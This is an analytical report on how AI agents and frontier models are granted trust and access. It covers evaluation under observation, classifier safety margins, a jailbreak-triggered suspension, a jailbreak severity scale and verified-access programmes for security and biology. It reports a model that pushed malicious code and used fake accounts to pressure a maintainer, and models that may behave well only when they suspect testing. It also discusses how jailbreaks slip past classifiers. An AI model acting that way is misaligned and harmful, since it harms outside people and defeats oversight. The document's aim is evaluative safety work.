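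**A chain of agents can be less reliable than any of its members.** AWS gives a chain the permissions of its lowest-ranked agent, and Schachter requires approval for a whole sequence if any step needs it. Both rules stop a weak agent from using a stronger agent's permissions, but neither accounts for how failures accumulate across the chain. If each of five agents fails independently 1.5% of the time, at least one fails in 7.3% of runs. To keep the chain's failure rate below 2% by scoring the agents separately, the shop would need about 740 clean sessions from each. Scoring the chain as a single task would be quicker, because it takes 148 clean runs, and would also capture mistakes in the handovers.

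### Agents that behave differently under observation

Better records could fix most of these problems, but they would not be enough for an agent that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing or watching it. Even a complete and accurate record might not describe what that agent does at other times.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met this difficulty after one of its cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access during the test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

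In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated hacking challenges based on 100 scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included a statement that it might be in a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether it would keep to its instructions and limits. Such statements were much more common in the newer Anthropic models' runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation. The rate fell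 only among Anthropic's models, while among OpenAI's it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks because, when the model didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. A trust score would count those runs as clean and might lead to wider permissions, which could remove the obstacles.

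A safe agent and an agent that misbehaves only when unobserved will both produce a clean record under observation, so even a long record can't help tell them apart. If an agent believes it is being observed in some sessions but not others, only the sessions where it believes it is unobserved show how it behaves when unobserved. Suppose it believed it was being observed in 180 of 200 clean sessions. The remaining 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13% when it thinks nobody is watching, while the full record suggests a limit of 1.5%. The shop can't count those 20 separately because it doesn't know which ones they are.

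Developers can partly address this problem by reading the model's reasoning and comparing the runs in which it mentions a possible test with those in which it doesn't. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question, but the 2% figure could also be too low.

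A trust score can also be based on real work instead of tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed an earlier Mythos model before releasing it more widely inside the company, but the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The paper argues for staged deployment in which developers keep monitoring a model and periodically renew its authorisation. Real tasks are harder to mistake for tests, and some last longer than any test could, but the agent may still know that its developer keeps logs.

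AWS mixes a small number of artificial cases with known right answers into an agent's normal work. These cases are useful only if the agent can't recognise them, but GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of its simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. Copies of real past tasks would probably be more convincing. A company can also pick real sessions to examine at random after the work is finished, so that nothing in a session indicates whether it will be examined.

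Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as strong evidence even if the model says it thinks the test is simulated, partly because Mythos 5 had dismissed real people as simulated during the original incident. It often gave invalid reasons, such as that a file of instructions for AI coding tools showed that the project's maintainer was an AI. An automated grader might accept the same excuses, which is a risk for scores like AWS's that give credit for the quality of an agent's reasoning.

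The most practical reply is to keep monitoring the agent after its promotion. If it behaves well whenever it thinks someone might be watching, its record under monitoring is good evidence of how it will behave under monitoring in future. That record supports letting the agent act without prior approval while the company keeps logs, reviews random sessions and can stop it. It isn't enough to justify removing those checks too, or allowing actions so harmful that discovering them afterwards would be too late.

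## Claude Fable 5: access withdrawn, restored and widened

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has expert-level skills in hacking and biology, and without safeguards it could contribute to harms too large to correct afterwards. In the two months after its release in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model, restored it and then let it answer more questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a milder version of the same process. Nobody has published a case of real-world harm that led to any of these decisions.

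| Date in 2026 | Change of access | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with unusually broad blocking | Laboratory tests |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for everyone after a US export order | A demonstrated weakness |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners at the government's request | Capabilities shown before release |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Laboratory tests of a new classifier, and promises from Anthropic |
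| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public | Government tests |
| 7 August | Anthropic cuts blocked biology requests by about 85% | Laboratory tests, after complaints from users |

### The safety margin

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 has extra safety classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

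No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the safety margin. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past what the classifier blocks, and when the margin is wide, the requests they let through are still harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

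Moving the edge trades one kind of error for another. Suppose users send a million cybersecurity requests a month, and 100 of them are meant for attacks:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Attack requests missed | 10 | 2 |

The wide margin stops eight more attack requests and blocks 40,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each attack request stopped. The wide margin is worth using if missing an attack request does more than 5,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

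The same reasoning applies to a single request. Let q be the chance that it is harmful, L the harm if the model answers a harmful request, and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking pays on average if

q × L > (1 − q) × c

For small q, this puts the edge at about c/L. If a false positive costs $1 and an answered attack request costs $1 million, the company should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Nearly everything it blocks will then be harmless, so a large number of false positives doesn't prove that the edge is in the wrong place. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 lowers c, because the user still gets an answer.

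At launch, Anthropic had only test results to go on. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 equally skilled attackers each spending an hour a day would find an average of three a day. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, and required customer data to be stored for 30 days so that it could detect them.

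### The export order

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive raised this with senior government officials. The next evening, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

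Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, as Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials also believed that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the model's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic hadn't taken this seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied any refusal and said officials had given it no details and 90 minutes to pull Fable 5.

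Nolan cites the one report of actual misuse, a news story saying the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in their talks.

The government therefore seems to have acted on a precursor, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. But California named the incidents that worried it, and its rules entitle a company to a hearing within 21 days, whereas the Commerce Department sent a private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Export control experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that the rules don't cover remote access to a model, so the department may have lacked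 the legal power to act.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

The harm that counts in this argument is what a model adds to the harm attackers could already do with other tools. Suppose a hacker using publicly available tools has a 20% chance of breaking into a company, and a break-in costs $1 million. A jailbroken model that raises the chance to 21% adds $10,000 of expected loss, while one that raises it to 60% adds $400,000. Blaming the model for the whole expected loss in the first case would put its harm at $210,000, which is 21 times too high. L in the safety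 margin formula should also be this added harm. If an attacker could easily get the same answer elsewhere, blocking it prevents almost no harm and still makes the model less useful to harmless users.

Anthropic later tested the claim and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Opus 4.8 would have answered instead if Fable 5's classifier had worked, and an American order can't stop Chinese military intelligence from using Kimi. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

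Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response was out of line with what the report contained. According to Fortune (2026), officials were not persuaded and maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

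There are good reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's argument. A demonstration shows only the minimum a jailbreak can do, because researchers may stop once they have proved their point. The more important question was whether the same method could reach abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. Anthropic says it could not, but neither side has published the report. The published comparison also covers only whether the other models could do the task, not how quickly or cheaply. A weaker model might be slower or more expensive to use, and Anthropic's launch post had warned that models of this class make attacks easier and cheaper.

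The argument also works better for one company than for an industry. If ten public models can all find a certain kind of flaw, withdrawing one changes little, so each developer could truthfully say that its own model adds no harm, even though withdrawing all ten might change a lot. Every release also raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could make attackers much more capable without any single step looking dangerous.

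On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the flaws in the report, although almost all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. A short pause to find out how far the method reached would still have been defensible. Stopping access for almost three weeks is harder to justify, because the government never showed the public what harm it feared, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

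### How Fable 5 came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This makes sense if the main worry was who would use the model, since Anthropic knew who these users were.

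The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 similar attempts from one account should be easy to notice.

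The 99% figure also covers only a technique that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic published results on previously unseen attacks for Claude Code's classifier, but it has not done so for Fable 5's new one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can't fully explain why the government changed its mind.

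Anthropic's promises probably mattered as well. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He named no jailbreak rate or severity that would lead him to do so, so Anthropic can't tell how close it is to another suspension.

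The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending systems. If a false positive keeps a defender from fixing a flaw, the flaw stays open to attackers, so a wider margin may cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the secret threshold

On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of the public. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and didn't want this to become the long-term default. In OpenAI's tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

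OpenAI planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. About 20 trusted partners can provide good evidence on that question. But the government had approved these customers because it didn't expect them to misuse the model, so they can provide very little evidence about misuse.

The evidence on misuse had to come from tests. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model and that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The government then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July. The public doesn't know what the concerns were or what OpenAI changed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who complained that officials were deciding access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

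The government was already setting up a more regular process. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary testing framework. Developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release.

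The White House finished the framework by early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Those break-ins can't have prompted the framework, because the June order had already set the deadline. The White House has no plans to publish the framework (Forlini, 2026). By 12 August, it had announced no agreements with companies (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

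The framework relies on testing before release, with a capability threshold that works like a fixed tier. The American threshold is classified, so developers can't calculate from public information whether they will cross it, as they can with the EU's compute threshold. Officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy may stop developers from tuning a model to score just below the threshold, but it removes much of the predictability that makes fixed tiers attractive. The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

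### Grading jailbreaks

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale grades jailbreaks as precursors, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

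| Axis | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | It works for more kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain it more easily |

They add up the scores to get a starting level, which they can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0, no matter how broad or well known the jailbreak is.

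Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would be severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Fable 5's classifiers follow the same principle. They are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but Anthropic treats finding easier ones as low risk.

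This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it complicates the long-term record. If Anthropic found ten serious jailbreaks one year and five the next, its safeguards might have improved, or rival models might have caught up, so that the other five now scored CJS-0. Each score would need a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The exposure, measured here in hours of testing, will also change, because Anthropic has opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

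Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first could give expert-level help with one devastating attack, while the second might be a minor trick. Assessors can raise the level in such cases, so the final rating depends a lot on their judgement.

The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, but it would have shown both sides which measurement they needed. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's jailbreak gave no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. If officials were right that it unlocked the model's full abilities, it would have scored high on capability gain and probably on breadth. Someone other than the developer should make that measurement, because a low score lets the developer avoid restricting its product.

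### Biology and the errors nobody reports

On 7 August, Anthropic widened access by letting Fable 5 answer more biology questions, a change unrelated to the dispute with the government. Fable 5 had been sending almost all biology questions to a weaker model, even ones about lab results or schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, took advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

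Better training can reduce a classifier's false positives without letting more misuse through, but simply moving the boundary of what it blocks can't. Anthropic appears to have done both. It checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research (research that could help either medicine or weapons), but it didn't publish a miss rate to compare with the 85%. Fable 5 still won't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic plans to open these subjects only to researchers it has vetted.

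Anthropic is unlikely to learn soon from the model's use whether the new limit is safe. Suppose the change lets Fable 5 answer 85,000 more biology requests a month. By the rule of three, Anthropic would need to see 3 million of these without any misuse to show that fewer than one in a million is harmful, which would take about three years. If it noticed only one in ten cases of misuse, it would need about 29 years. Anthropic has already released two successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

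False positives, by contrast, come to light within days, because users see a notice whenever a weaker model answers. Many complained about Fable 5 almost at once. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). False negatives can go unnoticed because someone who gets dangerous help has reason to keep quiet, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which tools the attacker used.

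In the earlier example of two groups of AI users, permissions that were too narrow tended to last because blocked requests produced no outcomes to observe. With Fable 5, blocked users could complain, so everyday use created pressure to widen access. Their complaints show that blocking causes problems for users, but not how much misuse it prevents. A company that responded only to complaints would keep shrinking the safety margin until something went badly wrong.

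Users can see false positives only if the company makes them visible. At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. Critics found the policy in a 319-page technical document within hours, and Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. If the limits had stayed hidden, a user with a harmless request might have blamed the model for a poor answer, and Anthropic would have lost its best evidence of overblocking.

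Finding misuse that the classifiers missed takes more deliberate work. Anthropic could have outside testers attack the classifiers on a regular schedule, and publish the miss rate whenever it reports a change in false positives. It could also review a random sample of the requests that the classifiers allowed, but it would have to do so within 30 days, after which it deletes almost all of the stored data. If investigators discovered an attack three months later, Anthropic usually couldn't check whether Fable 5 had helped.

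## Verified access for security and biology work

Fable 5's public safeguards block many harmless questions about security and biology, partly because a classifier receives the request but little information about the person who sent it. With verified access, the developer checks a user's identity and purpose, then grants capabilities unavailable to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

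### What checking the user achieves

A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from an attacker who wants to exploit them, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of such a flaw, and 100 of them are attackers. The developer's checks admit 90% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers:

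| | Everyone who asks | Admitted after checks |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 9,900 | 8,910 |
| Attackers | 100 | 5 |
| Attackers' share | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,800 |

If helping an attacker does 500 times as much harm as refusing a defender, the developer should refuse the whole group but answer the people it has admitted. But the five attackers who get through are probably the most capable ones, because setting up a convincing company or stealing a defender's account takes skill. If helping each of them did 2,000 times as much harm as refusing a defender, answering the admitted group would no longer be worthwhile.

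### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with two programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos, to organisations that secure critical software. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that there were initially about 50. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. In October, Anthropic announced that a new version would offer three tiers, all with access to Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

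| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main evidence | Photo ID, plus registration details for a business | Proof of professional testing work | Authority to test such systems, and examples of work the Red Team tier blocks |
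| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team attacks systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. A company's own red team has to document the company's security programme, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show its skill through certificates, public research or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as recent credit for a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for the Specialized tier.

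Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The last rule applies only when attackers reveal their purpose, so Anthropic also has to look for signs of misuse in members' activity.

Approval normally covers only a member's work on its own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve customers, and its customers may not prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who can only receive a suggested patch has much less chance of steering the model towards an attack. The restriction lets Anthropic extend some of the benefit to customers without vetting each one, although a list of unpatched flaws would still be useful to an attacker.

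### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

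OpenAI illustrates the difference with two requests. When a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw, the public version refuses, but the verified version writes it. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, the verified version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack. The request doesn't show who owns the website, so OpenAI has to find that out some other way. It expects to broaden access as it gets better at verifying users, limiting them to approved uses, and monitoring for misuse.

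### Biology

*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, by Liu, describes a Life Sciences Verification Program that Anthropic announced alongside those models. It offers vetted people and organisations looser biology safeguards, but its detailed criteria don't appear to be public. Anthropic's biology safeguards apply in every cyber tier, so a security team's cyber approval doesn't loosen them. Anthropic has also said that some projects in its grant programme for rare-disease research may be eligible for exemptions from its biology classifiers.

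*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes OpenAI's offer of sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, for teams that build defences against disease. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. OpenAI also gives access to selected American and allied government partners.

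Applicants describe their team, their project and how they will conduct it responsibly. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives priority to those with a clear plan for sharing their results. This makes sense for a public-health grant but may conflict with security, since some findings about dangerous organisms would be unsafe to publish. Under OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful.

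### Credentials and conduct

The programmes differ in detail, but all three with published terms check much more before access than they promise to measure afterwards:

| Programme | Judged in advance | Judged on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Identity, security controls, stated work, and professional credentials for the higher tiers | Automated flags with human review. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access after violations |
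| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Identity, intended use, account security and how many people the work could protect | Monitoring for abuse. OpenAI can lower quotas, move a user down a tier or remove access |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | The institution's mission, expertise, governance and project plan | Monitoring. OpenAI can narrow or revoke access |

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says OpenAI will expand access based on "evidence and real signals of trust". The published criteria mostly concern who the user is. Individuals must pass an identity check, and those who want a higher tier must also authenticate themselves as defenders. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds intended use, security practices and defensive impact, all of which OpenAI can assess before the user's first request.

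A user's access can change within hours based on their identity. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. The researcher had not built up any new record of safe use in between.

Neither company promises wider access for a good record in its published terms. A member who uses the Defense tier for a year without a violation still has to supply the same credentials for the Red Team tier as a new applicant. Being blocked is the only experience that clearly helps, because applicants for the Specialized tier have to show what they can't do in the tier below. This is evidence that they need wider access, but it doesn't show that they would use it safely.

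An applicant's earlier work elsewhere provides some evidence of outcomes. A CVE credit shows that someone found a real flaw and reported it, and a client reference shows that a paying customer trusted the firm. But that work may not have involved AI, and the records don't show what the applicant did with any flaws it never reported.

If clean use automatically earned more access, a patient attacker could behave well in a lower tier until it reached a higher one. A year of clean malware analysis is also weak evidence of how a team would use a model that writes exploits, just as the shop agent's clean record on order questions was weak evidence of how it would handle refunds. Still, Anthropic could give some credit for results that outsiders can check, such as flaws that a member found with Claude, reported privately and helped to fix. An attacker could earn this credit by reporting minor flaws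 and keeping the most useful one for itself, so such results should supplement credentials rather than replace them.

Neither company says in its terms or announcements for these programmes how many members have misused their access or lost it. Even a report of no misuse would mean little without an estimate of how much misuse the monitoring detects. A useful report would include the number of members, confirmed violations and removals, how much members used the models, and the results of tests in which staff imitate misuse to see whether the monitoring detects it.

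### The benefits so far

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity.

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the partners who replied were the ones that used the model most.

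Outsiders can't see what partners fixed in their own products, but Anthropic publishes a record of its open-source scans. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, went through the figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376, of which 94.2% were valid |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

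About 12% of the reported flaws therefore have a patch. Many of the reports are recent, so the share should rise. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only the 217 flaws that Anthropic's record marks as fixed. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

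VulnCheck's criticism about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic lacks the staff to check every finding, and has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, maintainer of the widely used program curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Reviewing such reports leaves maintainers less time for serious flaws. A count of misuse would miss this harm, because everyone involved was trying to help.

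OpenAI's main figure is that its tool Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April 2026. Counting flaws fixed is better than counting flaws found, but Codex Security, which scans code and proposes patches, is separate from the verified access program. The figure shows that AI can help defenders, but it doesn't show that verifying users and then loosening their safeguards helps them.

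### What would show fewer attacks

This work is meant to reduce successful attacks, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* see fixing flaws, more than finding them, as the bottleneck.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But the number would also be low if defenders patched the flaws before attackers could use them, which is Glasswing's goal. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws that others found.

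Other people would also have found some of the flaws anyway. VulnCheck counts more than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings as duplicates, and expects more as other people discover flaws that are still waiting for a fix. For these, the most Anthropic's work did was get the flaws fixed sooner.

Anthropic could run a better test by admitting equally qualified organisations in random order and comparing those admitted early with those still waiting. High demand has already delayed its Red Team reviews, so applicants are waiting anyway. Comparing existing members with other organisations would be misleading, because members had to have good security to get in.

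Such a trial would have to be large. Let p₁ be the yearly chance of a serious breach without access and p₂ the chance with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

organisations. If access cut the risk from 10% to 8%, that would be about 3,200 in each group. If it halved the risk to 5%, about 430 would be enough. The 75-person cap limits users within an organisation, not the number of organisations, so the smaller trial might be feasible if demand is high enough.

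The comparison could still be biased. Teams with better tools may notice more breaches, which would make access look harmful, so the researchers should use a measure that depends less on the team's own detection, such as insurance claims. When a member fixes a flaw in shared software, organisations on the waiting list benefit too, which would make access look less useful than it is.

The trial would also not count most attacks that the programme makes possible, because a member who misuses access will usually attack someone outside both groups. To estimate a net reduction, investigators would have to trace attacks back to verified accounts and subtract them from the attacks prevented. Even this would not work for biology, because deliberate outbreaks are so rare that a few years without one would be expected with or without the programme. OpenAI has promised to measure both misuse risk and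 defensive benefit in its biodefence work, but for the worst harms it will have to rely on tests and expert judgement.

### Defenders without a record

Credentials favour established people. A small testing firm that lacks a strong credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A freelance tester can't apply for the Red Team tier as an individual, whatever their record. Newcomers may lose work to firms with better tools, which makes it harder for them to get the client work they need to qualify.

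Anthropic can reply that individuals can join the Defense tier with little more than a photo ID and a description of their work, and that anyone can report flaws found with ordinary tools. OpenAI plans to reach small hospitals and water utilities through security companies that already serve them. These routes are more useful to people who need protection than to people who want to become professional testers. A developer could give aspiring testers trial access for one project, limited to an isolated copy of a system whose owner has agreed to the test. They would build a track record, and any mistakes would damage only the copy.

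### Who gets to decide

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the programmes as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI considers it inappropriate to decide centrally who may defend themselves, and prefers objective criteria and automated checks. But it still writes the criteria, and prioritises organisations whose work protects many people.

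The companies also have a conflict of interest, because they sell their own security products. Anthropic doesn't yet allow security firms to sell products that let customers prompt a model with looser safeguards. This rule has a sound safety reason, but it also restricts possible competitors of Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security.

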